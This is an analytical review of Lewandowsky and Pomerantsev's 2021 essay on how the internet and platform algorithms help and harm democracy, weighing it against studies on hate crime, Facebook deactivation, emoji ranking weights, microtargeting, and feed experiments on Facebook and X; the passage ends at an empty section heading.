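# Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev's "Technology and democracy": how the internet helps and harms democracy, and how it might be governed

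## The essay and the two views of the internet it tries to reconcile

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev's *Technology and democracy* (2021) is a nine-page essay about how the internet affects democratic politics. They argue that the internet both expands and erodes democracy, that the harm comes from the interaction between human attention and the business model of online platforms, and that the public should gain power over those platforms. The full title adds *a paradox wrapped in a contradiction inside an irony*, a play on Winston Churchill's 1939 description of Russia as a riddle wrapped in a mystery inside an enigma. The three nouns don't correspond to three parts of the argument.

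Stephan Lewandowsky is a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol. He began with computer models of how people make decisions, then studied why they keep believing false things. In 2005 he led a study in which Americans went on believing claims about the Iraq War even after learning that the claims had been officially retracted. Peter Pomerantsev, then at Johns Hopkins University, came to the subject from journalism. He had worked in Russian television in the 2000s and later wrote two books on propaganda, one about that world and one about online influence campaigns. Both had already published recommendations for a better internet, Lewandowsky with other behavioural scientists and Pomerantsev with the historian Anne Applebaum.

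The essay went online on 9 December 2021 in *Memory, Mind & Media*, a new journal about how media and technology shape what people and societies remember and forget. The journal's first volume is dated 2022. In a short blog version, Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev place the essay in the journal's inaugural collection. They meant it partly as an agenda for the field. It contains no new data and covers most of the studies behind it in a single clause each, so what those studies did is worth revisiting.

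Most large platforms are free to use and make money by selling their users' attention to advertisers, a model called the attention economy. A longer dwell time (how long a user stays) lets a platform show more advertising and earn more revenue. Deibert (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, stresses that platforms also watch their users closely in order to target the advertisements. A feed algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other side's supporters, as distinct from disagreement with them over policy. Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025), in *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, describe the United States, for example, as a country where people dislike the other side without disagreeing with it very much.

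### The case that the internet harms democracy

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev begin with the retreat of democracy around the world, citing international indices, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the unlawful suspension of the British parliament in 2019. They grant that the causes of this retreat are hard to disentangle. They then base their case against the internet on a few studies, the first of which is about dictatorships.

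Rød and Weidmann, in *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), studied 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010 and found that heavier press censorship predicted a larger share of the population online. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the internet threatened dictators, since those who most fear public opinion should then be the slowest to let it in. They measured that fear by press censorship, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten more points predicted roughly 0.3 percentage points more of the population online, compared with an average of only about 5 per cent online across these observations. The pattern held when they used censorship from three years earlier, and internet coverage did not predict later censorship.

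They think this is because the internet is easier to police than its admirers assumed. In many autocracies a state company runs the connections, so the government can filter what comes in and see who reads what. The first people online also tend to be urban and educated, the group that political challengers come from. Their example is Saudi Arabia, with censorship well above the average for autocracies, about 15 million people online, and no serious threat to the regime on record.

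Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev cite only this half of the paper. Rød and Weidmann also tested whether internet coverage changed a regime's chances of moving towards democracy, and they found no effect in either direction. In the individual cases they examined from 2006 to 2010, the less connected autocracies had eleven shifts towards democracy and none away from it, while the more connected ones had seven towards and eight away. Rød and Weidmann read this as leaning towards repression, but the counts are small. The paper is therefore better evidence of autocrats' expectations of the internet than of its actual effects on their regimes.

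The hate-crime studies come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) examined attacks on refugees in Germany, where the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland had built a large following on Facebook. They compared otherwise similar municipalities and found that surges of anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more attacks where people used social media more. But those places might differ in some other way, or the same news might drive both the posts and the violence. To address this, the two economists used internet and Facebook outages, which interrupt the posts and have nothing to do with refugees. In the 2018 version of the paper, they reported that outages "fully undo" the link. In the abstract of the published version, they claim more cautiously that social media can spread violence by carrying extreme views further, and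 the hostility itself may well come from elsewhere.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019), in *Social media and xenophobia*, found something similar in Russia, but with a condition that the essay omits. More social media led to more ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Cities with ties to the first users of VKontakte, Russia's main social network, had adopted it sooner for reasons unrelated to local politics, and the researchers used this to estimate its effect. Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, later used the same kind of method in the United States. They traced Twitter's spread to its early adopters at a 2007 festival in Texas, and found a sizeable rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries in counties with more Twitter use.

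On voting, the essay relies on Max Schaub and Davide Morisi (2020), who used surveys from Italy and Germany and found that people who got their political information online were more likely to vote for populist parties. Since populist voters might prefer the internet, Schaub and Morisi used local broadband coverage to isolate the part of internet use that depends on access rather than preference, and the relationship held. But the finding concerns broadband in general and is little evidence about social media in particular. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev also class a vote for a populist party as anti-democratic behaviour, which requires further argument.

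### The case that it helps

The opposing view, that the internet helps democracy, was prominent in 2011, when protesters across the Arab world rose against their rulers and observers gave Facebook much of the credit. *Time* magazine put Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian who had used Facebook to mobilise protesters, on its list of the hundred most influential people. The political scientist Larry Diamond had already given the name "liberation technology" to communication tools that widen political, social and economic freedom.

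A dictator who controls the newspapers and television stations controls both what citizens hear and what they know about each other. Someone who would join a crowd of a hundred thousand won't join a crowd of ten, and can't tell in advance how big the crowd will be. Messages between ordinary internet users help people learn how many others will join, and also bring news of how people live elsewhere.

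For years there was little evidence that this decided events in 2011. Weidmann (2015), introducing a journal issue on the subject, wrote that there was little scientific support for calling Facebook and Twitter key catalysts of the Arab Spring. *From the web to the streets* (2017) offers better evidence for the general claim, finding that internet use made protest more likely in authoritarian states but not in democracies, where information already moved fairly freely. This is compatible with Rød and Weidmann's null result, because protests can happen without changing anything. In a later book, Weidmann and Rød concluded that whether the technology helps activists or autocrats depends partly on violent repression and the form of government.

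For protest more widely, Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev cite John Jost and colleagues (2018), who reviewed movements in the United States, Spain, Turkey and Ukraine. Protesters there used social media to coordinate logistics and to spread the anger and encouragement that motivate people to take part. The review makes a good case that organisers relied on these tools. It is harder to tell how many of the protests would have happened without them, but the 2017 result suggests that in democracies many would have.

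Later, the essay cites Christopher Starke and colleagues (2016), who compared 157 countries and found less official corruption where more people had internet access. It is plausible that internet access reduces corruption, since officials have more to fear when anyone can publish what they did. But the finding is a correlation between countries, and Rød and Weidmann had warned about this type of correlation because governments with better institutions are also more willing to allow internet access.

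### Two experiments on leaving Facebook

An experiment avoids that problem, and "Technology and democracy" cites two. Both randomly assigned some people to leave Facebook and compared them with people who stayed. The essay uses one as evidence of harm and the other as evidence of benefit.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users in the United States before the midterm elections of November 2018 and asked each how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. About three in five would do it for less than 102 dollars. The researchers randomly assigned these users either to be paid to leave Facebook or to carry on as usual.

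Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, tested the effects of leaving Facebook for a week in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s and ethnic parties still dominate politics. They ran the experiment during the week in July when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide and arguments about the war are most intense. They recruited people who followed at least one news or political page and randomly assigned 556 of them either to deactivate their accounts or to keep them active. A script checked twice a day that the deactivated profiles stayed down. Before starting, the researchers recorded their prediction that a week without Facebook would make people warmer towards other ethnic groups.

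The table gives the effects of leaving in standard deviations, a unit that compares a change with the ordinary spread of people's answers.

| | Allcott and colleagues | Asimovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Time off Facebook | Four weeks, autumn 2018 | One week, July 2019 |
| People compared | Roughly 1,700 | 353 (159 left, 194 stayed) |
| Main measure of division | Political polarisation: down 0.16 | Regard for other ethnic groups: down 0.24 |
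| News knowledge | Down 0.19 | Down 0.27 |
| Anxiety | Down 0.10 | Down 0.37 |

The results in the last two rows agree. People who leave Facebook know less about the news and feel calmer. The results in the row above conflict, because a fall in polarisation is good and a fall in regard for one's neighbours is bad. The Bosnian prediction failed outright. For scale, Asimovic and colleagues note that 0.24 is a third of the rise in American affective polarisation between 1978 and 2016.

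Part of the conflict between the two studies arises because they measured different things. The fall in the American study came mainly from people's views on policy issues. Their feelings towards the other party, which are much closer to what the Bosnian team asked about, changed too little to tell apart from chance.

What people did with the free time may explain the rest. In both countries, those who left Facebook saw more of their friends and family. In much of Bosnia that means more time with one's own ethnic group, in a week when people talk about the war. To test this explanation, Asimovic and colleagues used census data to split the participants' towns by how ethnically mixed they were. Leaving Facebook clearly lowered people's regard for other groups in the more uniform towns but had no effect in the mixed ones. They also checked whether the result could be explained by messages of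 reconciliation filling Facebook that week, but most articles on the biggest news pages stressed the divisions.

It's a good explanation, but the team proposed it after seeing the result, and the sample was small. More people also dropped out of the group told to leave Facebook than out of the group told to stay. Three of the researchers, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), then repeated the design in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* reports that they could not reproduce the main effect, and that the pattern linked to people's offline surroundings appeared only among the participants from 2021. A French experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, used measures from both earlier studies to test how people felt about rival parties and about citizens of North African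 and sub-Saharan descent. Leaving Facebook had essentially no effect on either. The Bosnian finding now looks local at best, and it was the essay's only experimental evidence of a benefit.

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev could not have known about those later results, but they made two avoidable mistakes in using the original two studies. They say the Bosnian participants "voluntarily deactivated" their accounts, but the comparison is informative only because participants were randomly assigned to do so. They also list the American experiment among the evidence that social media can cause behaviour "ranging from ethnic hate crimes to voting for populist parties", though it measured neither.

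### The paradox

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev draw what they call a fundamental paradox from this mixed evidence. They write of social media and the internet as a whole, "They erode democracy and they expand democracy." Autocrats and activists use the same tools, which lead people both to obey and to protest. The tools give a voice to the marginalised, but they also give reach to fanatics and extremists. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev add that each of these views seems to have analysis or data behind it, which makes the paradox hard to resolve.

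Some of these pairs are compatible, just as a telephone network can serve both the police and the people they are chasing. A real contradiction would require opposite effects on the same outcome in similar places, which the studies above rarely show. They do suggest that much depends on the setting, such as how nationalist a Russian city already was before social media arrived. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev look instead to "pressure points", where a trait of human cognition and a feature of online design combine to strain democracy.

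## How the essay explains the paradox: attention, algorithms and unequal knowledge

The idea of pressure points comes from an earlier report, also called *Technology and Democracy*, by the Joint Research Centre (2020), the European Commission's research service, with Lewandowsky as first author. Its premise is that technology changes quickly but the basic principles of human behaviour don't, so lawmakers who understand how people respond to online design needn't always be catching up with technology. It lists four pressure points: the attention economy, "choice architectures" (defaults and other designs that steer users, for example towards lenient privacy settings), algorithms that select content, and misinformation and disinformation.

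Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev keep attention and algorithms, treat misinformation as a product of the two, and largely drop choice architectures. They then add an argument about power. Platforms earn money from attention, so they use algorithms to show people whatever holds it. These algorithms work precisely and in secret. The secrecy creates a power asymmetry, in which platforms know much about users while users and regulators know little about platforms. As a result, citizens have less freedom online than they seem to have. Some steps in this argument are much better supported than others.

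### Attention

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev cite research showing that people attend mostly to negative news and prefer to share messages in moral and emotional language. False stories suit these habits well because the people inventing them aren't limited to what happened and can make them as alarming as they like. One cited study found that fake news headlines were more negative than real ones and expressed more disgust and anger.

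This explains why false stories can do well, but not how many of them people see. The essay describes a "flood of disinformation", whereas the Joint Research Centre had concluded a year earlier that misinformation is generally a small part of the average person's media diet. The Centre added that the problem looks much bigger when all misleading content is counted, not only outright fake news. Awe-inspiring news also holds people's attention, as Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev mention, and platforms have the same reason to promote it.

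Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev accept that people liked bad news long before the internet, but argue that the web has strengthened this bias by producing far more information and measuring exactly how each user responds to it.

Their main evidence on quantity comes from *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019), which used 43 billion tweets to list the world's 50 most used hashtags in every hour. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags made the list, for an average of 17.5 hours each. In 2016, 36,703 made it, for an average of 11.9 hours each. Topics still reached about the same peak, but they rose and fell faster. The researchers could reproduce this pattern in a mathematical model by raising only the rate at which people produce and consume content. In the model, a topic grows because people imitate each other, fades as they get bored with it,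 and competes with other topics for limited attention.

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev infer that leaders become harder to hold to account when the public forgets a transgression within hours. But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured how quickly hashtags turned over on a list, not accountability. A scandal can run through dozens of hashtags and stay in the news for months, even if each hashtag lasts half a day. It's also hard to attribute the change to social media. The same study found acceleration in the phrases used in books over a century and in cinema ticket sales over four decades, but almost none in visits to Wikipedia, which is also online.

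The essay's other example is Prime Minister Boris Johnson's suspension of the British parliament in 2019. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev say he did it to escape scrutiny of his Brexit plans, and on 24 September the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully. Within five days, British searches for "prorogation", the formal term for such a suspension, had fallen by 93 per cent on Google Trends. Within two months they were back near zero, and Johnson then won an election. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev date the suspension to 24 August, but the Queen approved it on 28 August and Parliament closed in September.

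The choice of measure weakens the argument, though the wrong date does not. People look up an obscure word to learn what it means and seldom need to do so again. The dispute had also ended with prompt accountability, since the ruling annulled the suspension and members of parliament returned the next day. Search data can't show whether those who voted for Johnson in December had forgotten the affair or remembered it and didn't mind.

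The argument about overload is more persuasive. Buying a newspaper takes one decision, while reading a feed takes a small decision about every post. People who make more of these choices may get more varied news, but they are also more likely to trust a bad source at some point. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev also draw on theoretical work, which Lewandowsky co-wrote, on how overload could divide people who argue in good faith. People have to simplify a problem that is too complex to hold in mind, and two people who simplify it differently may end up with incompatible views of it. The theory explains how such a disagreement could arise, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

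### Algorithms

Nobody could find much on the internet without some filtering. A search for "Georgia", in the essay's example, should return different results in Atlanta and Tbilisi. Most people also welcome film and restaurant recommendations. But Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev argue that the algorithms that do this filtering ultimately serve the platform. They compare a feed to a supermarket that puts junk food where shoppers will grab it, which satisfies a craving but contributes to obesity. Similarly, a feed may satisfy a momentary desire for emotional engagement while helping closed, anti-democratic communities to form.

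The comparison captures a real difference between what people click on and what they would choose on reflection. But it is an analogy, and experiments are needed to test whether feeds affect people's politics in this way. Researchers later ran such experiments. In 2020 the Joint Research Centre had already called the evidence on filter bubbles (feeds that show people only what they already agree with) ambiguous.

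Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev also object that companies keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders have to infer how the algorithms work from what they do. Journalists and researchers have worked out which words the iPhone's autocorrect leaves out, and how Facebook delivers political advertisements. Such work has also exposed discriminatory advertising and stereotyped portrayals of Black Americans in Google's search results.

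According to Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev, documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen revealed in autumn 2021, as the essay was nearing completion, that Facebook gave particular prominence to anything that made people angry. The newspaper article they cite, Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), gives a more complicated account. Facebook's algorithm gives each post a score for each user by adding up many weighted signals. From 2017, every emoji reaction counted as much as five likes, whether it was "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". Facebook was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other, and it reasoned that an emoji showed a stronger response than a like.

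An "angry" reaction therefore counted for no more than a "love" reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the article for focusing on anger when all the new emojis had the same weight. "Angry" was also the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. With each reaction worth five likes, a week of "angry" clicks would equal only about 2 billion likes, compared with 55 billion for "love".

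Those totals don't show which posts drew the anger, however. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, so weighting all emojis equally did favour such posts. Facebook reduced the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, more than a year before the essay appeared, it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

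That result supports the claim that ranking affects what people see. But it fits poorly with Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev's view that disinformation and outrage are "a price we pay" for free services, because activity did not appear to fall when Facebook stopped rewarding anger. Employees had proposed lower weights in 2019, but managers rejected the proposals because they were wary of treating some emotions differently from others. Their refusal seems to have come more from corporate caution than from commercial need.

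The documents also suggest that the secrecy was only part of the problem, because Facebook's own engineers had full access to the code and still missed a flaw in it. Facebook tried to hold back harmful posts by halving their scores. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist at the company discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score of a billion would still reach the top of the feed after its score was halved.

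The company said it had not created the divisions. When The Wall Street Journal (2021) was investigating a wider change made to the ranking in 2018, company spokesman Andy Stone told the paper that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms existed. This is a fair point about where the divisions came from, but it leaves open whether the ranking made them worse.

### What platforms know and what users know

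Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev cite a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell to show how much platforms can learn about people. According to Stanford News (2015), 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. People who knew them completed a shorter one about them, and a computer model predicted their personality from the pages they had liked on Facebook. With 10 likes, the model was more accurate than a colleague. It needed 70 to be more accurate than a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes, enough for the model to be more accurate than a family member but not a spouse.

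The result is impressive, but accuracy was measured against how people described themselves on a questionnaire. Predicting those answers is a narrower skill than knowing someone as a spouse does, and it doesn't by itself enable anyone to change a person's mind.

The essay contrasts this with how little users know, reporting that between 27 and 62.5 per cent are unaware that Facebook selects what appears in their feed. The higher figure comes from Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, and represents 25 of 40 people in and around one town in Illinois. The lower figure apparently comes from a study by Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray. According to IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, 73 per cent of their respondents believed that Facebook hid some posts, which leaves 27 per cent.

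The essay also cites a survey of 147 students that doesn't fit this range. *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (Powers, 2017) reports that 24 per cent knew that Facebook leaves out some posts, 37 per cent thought it showed everything, and 39 per cent weren't sure. If being unsure counts as being unaware, 76 per cent were unaware.

Larger surveys are more reliable. In an August 2020 survey of 1,010 American adults, reported by Nieman Lab (2021), 58 per cent knew that an algorithm chose the stories on Facebook, while almost a quarter thought that journalists at the company did. In a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five European Union countries, listed by the Lisbon Council, 42 per cent said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds. That question is slightly different, since people can know about an algorithm without noticing it. The essay's own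 figures are weak, but its general point holds, because a large minority of users don't know that algorithms choose what they see.

Eslami and colleagues showed their participants the posts that Facebook had left out. Those who hadn't known about the algorithm were surprised and angry, and some had believed that friends were deliberately excluding them. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feed as before, but learning about the algorithm had led them to use Facebook more actively and feel more in control of it. It did not show them why Facebook ranked posts as it did, which is what Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev care about most.

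Their clearest example of a platform guarding that knowledge is from August 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who were studying how misinformation spreads and how advertisers target users. Facebook said it was protecting privacy. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev write that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, quickly rejected this claim, and they conclude that Facebook acted to preserve its advantage. But the regulator said only that its privacy agreement with Facebook allowed exceptions for research in the public interest. This means the agreement didn't require Facebook to shut the researchers out, but it doesn't prove why Facebook did so. Whatever the reason, Facebook's ability to shut out people who were studying it is an example of the power the essay describes.

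### Persuasion, manipulation and choice

The argument ends with its strongest claim, that the freedom and choice offered by the internet are "largely illusory". Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev distinguish manipulation from persuasion. All political speech tries to persuade, but a manipulator secretly exploits a person's weaknesses to steer what they do. They see this danger in microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on personal data. If likes reveal personality and advertisers can choose an audience by its likes, they can target people's weaknesses without anyone else seeing it.

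Researchers disagree about whether this works. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched a person's level of extraversion or openness to new experience brought up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than ones that didn't. Dean Eckles and colleagues (2018) replied that this was not a proper randomised comparison. Facebook's software decides which users in an audience see an advertisement, so the people who saw the matching version may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to its wording. The products were also consumer goods, and a vote is probably harder to shift than a purchase. The Joint Research Centre called the effects of microtargeting "nuanced and difficult to assess", which seems right.

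Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev argue that if only a few people see a message, opponents can't rebut it, and a party can promise different things to different voters without anyone noticing. Their example is Germany's pro-market Free Democratic Party (FDP) in the September 2021 election. On Facebook, the party promised users with "green" interests more climate protection through a legal upper limit on carbon dioxide emissions, but it promised frequent travellers no state intervention, restrictions of freedom or prohibitions to address climate change.

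Taken literally, these promises contradict each other, because a legal limit on emissions is a state intervention. The FDP could reply that it favoured emissions trading, where the state caps total emissions but lets people and firms decide how to stay under the cap, so it doesn't have to ban flights. Both advertisements would then describe the same policy, each leaving out the part its audience would dislike. Politicians have always done this in speeches to different crowds, but a reporter can attend both speeches, while a frequent traveller who saw the advertisement on Facebook had no easy way of learning about the cap.

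However, Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev took the example from TargetLeaks, a website that exposed how German parties were targeting voters. Outsiders can therefore detect such cases with enough effort, even if Facebook's public archive of political advertisements is a poor tool for it. According to the essay's notes, more than 100,000 advertisements were missing from the archive.

All this makes a good case that voters often lack the information they need to judge a message, but "largely illusory" goes too far. Among the students Powers surveyed, 61 per cent knew they could adjust what Facebook showed them, and people still choose whom to follow and what to believe when someone else sorts their feed.

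### How much of the paradox this explains

The chain almost entirely explains how the internet erodes democracy, which is only half of the paradox. Benefits also appear at each stage: free services, useful filtering, a voice for everyone and less corruption. But most of them come from cheap communication and easy access to information, and would exist on an internet without advertising.

The chain doesn't explain all of the harm either. In the autocracies that Rød and Weidmann studied, the danger came from state control of internet connections. Censorship of that kind doesn't depend on how long users keep looking at content, and most of the years they studied were before Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006. The Joint Research Centre's *Fractured reality* (2026) partly fills this gap. It lists geopolitics as a challenge separate from human cognition and business models, and gives examples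 of foreign-controlled platforms that used algorithms to further their own interests.

Yet the pressure points could explain more of the internet's benefits to democracy than Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev use them to explain. Moral and emotional messages spread easily whether the target is a refugee or a corrupt official, and the protest movements that the essay cites relied on anger to bring people out. During Facebook's internal debate over the emoji, one employee argued that posts which provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. If so, the same mechanism produces both the harm and the benefit, and the question is when each prevails. The Russian evidence that social media led to more hate crime only where nationalism was already strong begins to answer that question.

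When Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev turn to remedies, they give a different version of the "fundamental paradox", in which people have more information than ever but know less than ever about how others produce, target and distribute it. The argument about secrecy and power explains quite well this second version, which is the one their proposals address.

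## Whether platforms and their algorithms cause the harm

Regulating platforms will help democracy only if platforms cause much of the harm, and in 2021 there was little direct evidence that they did. Most studies compared people or places with more and less internet use, and few isolated the effect of the feed algorithm. Researchers have since published experiments on live feeds at Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter), and Lewandowsky has co-written two large reviews of the evidence.

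### Differences between countries

The first review appeared eleven months after the essay. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, searched two academic databases for studies linking digital media use to political attitudes or behaviour. They kept 474 of the 3,509 articles they found and added 22 from earlier reviews, for a total of 496. For the ten outcomes that researchers had studied most, they counted 354 findings and classed each as good or bad for democracy. For example, they counted it as good if people who used social media more were also more likely to vote, and as bad if those people trusted political institutions less.

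Most of these findings are only correlations, so the team looked separately at 24 articles that could support causal claims. Some were field experiments, while others relied on events that changed people's internet access for reasons unrelated to their politics, or followed the same people or places over time. Their results mostly agreed with the correlations. Digital media use increased political participation and tended to increase political knowledge, but it also reduced trust in institutions and increased polarisation and support for populists.

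Findings of benefit came mostly from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and findings of harm mainly from Europe, the United States and, to some extent, Russia. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect where researchers have looked. They found no causal study of participation in the authoritarian regimes of Africa or the Middle East. Researchers also mostly studied voting in established democracies and protest elsewhere.

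The pattern may also have arisen because the internet lowered political trust in both democracies and authoritarian countries, which was bad for democracy in the first group and possibly good for it in the second. In authoritarian parts of Asia, unrestricted internet access lowered trust in the political system, much as digital media did in democracies. In Malaysia, internet exposure reduced support for an authoritarian, populist government.

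This resolves the paradox better than the essay does. The essay's version sounds contradictory because it treats democracy as a single quantity, but people can vote more while trusting their institutions less. The two may even be connected, since anger at the other side is a reason to vote.

But the review counts findings, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The team could not calculate average effects because the studies measured their outcomes too differently. Only 13 of the 354 findings came from studies whose plans the researchers had registered in advance. The evidence of benefits also looks weaker in studies with open data. For outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, those studies produced 19 good findings and 14 bad ones, while studies without open data produced 103 and 33. The review is also not fully independent of the essay's evidence, because it includes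 the Russian hate-crime study.

### Switching the algorithm off

Studies of internet access can't separate the effects of the feed algorithm from those of everything else online. To do that, researchers have to change only the feed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics run such experiments during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the algorithm.

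The change greatly altered what people saw. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. They also spent much less time on the platforms. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over policy or political knowledge. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, companion experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts didn't change attitudes either.

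These results count against the essay's comparison of feeds to junk food, but the users who kept the algorithm weren't seeing an ordinary Facebook feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent during this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency changes may account for much of that gap.

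This is a good reason to doubt that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. It is a weaker objection to the finding on attitudes, which stayed the same even though the two groups saw very different feeds. The changes may have cancelled out, with more untrustworthy content pushing people one way and less incivility pushing them the other.

A more basic problem is that the participants had already been using the algorithm, many presumably for years. If it had changed their politics, three months without it might not reverse the change. In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, one of the project's researchers similarly said that the results didn't rule out that social media had created polarisation in the past.

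### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

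The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Differences are in percentage points.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Users who started on the other feed | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | No clear change |
| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | No clear change |
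| View Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | −7.4 | No clear change |
| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | No clear change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No clear change | No clear change |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1 per cent of posts against 14.6) and more posts by political activists. It cut the share of posts by news organisations from 26.7 per cent to 11.3. People who switched the algorithm on started following conservative activists. Those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people keep seeing them after switching the algorithm off. This could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. It would also fit the American experiment in which people who left Facebook became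 less polarised, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers randomised the feed, not which accounts people followed, so they can't show that people changed their minds because they followed activists. Only 556 of the 1,206 people in the switching-on comparison let the researchers see which accounts they followed. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm from people who never changed the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but can't exclude differences in personality.

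Still, the experiment supports an important part of the essay. A feed that X ranks by a method users can't see changed their opinions on a war and a criminal investigation within two months, and made them use X more. It is less certain that the attention economy is to blame. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement at a time when the most engaging political content happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues also raise the owner's preferences as a possible cause. The experiment took place after Elon Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced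 it in 2016, so Musk's preferences are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The result doesn't support the essay's claim that feeds help closed, anti-democratic communities form. People didn't come to dislike the other party more, and caring more about inflation or immigration is not anti-democratic. The algorithm also didn't cut people off from opposing views. Even in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, and Democrats saw a larger share of conservative content than in the chronological feed.

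In *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, Petrova (2026) reports on another study with a similar result, in which X's algorithm favoured posts that clashed with users' values, possibly because users replied to argue with them. If so, the attention economy can produce the opposite of a filter bubble, because angry replies also count as engagement. Algorithms only partly explain why some people see mostly their own side. In *Fractured reality*, the Joint Research Centre uses data on 208 million Facebook users to estimate that the algorithm accounts for roughly a third of the political segregation in news there, and people's own choices for the rest.

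*Fractured reality*, which Lewandowsky co-led, overstates the new evidence. It cites Gauthier and colleagues to support the claim that studies have "repeatedly confirmed" that algorithms polarised people, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation. A more generous reading is that the parties may have moved further apart on the issues, since opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. But Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

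### Moving hostile posts

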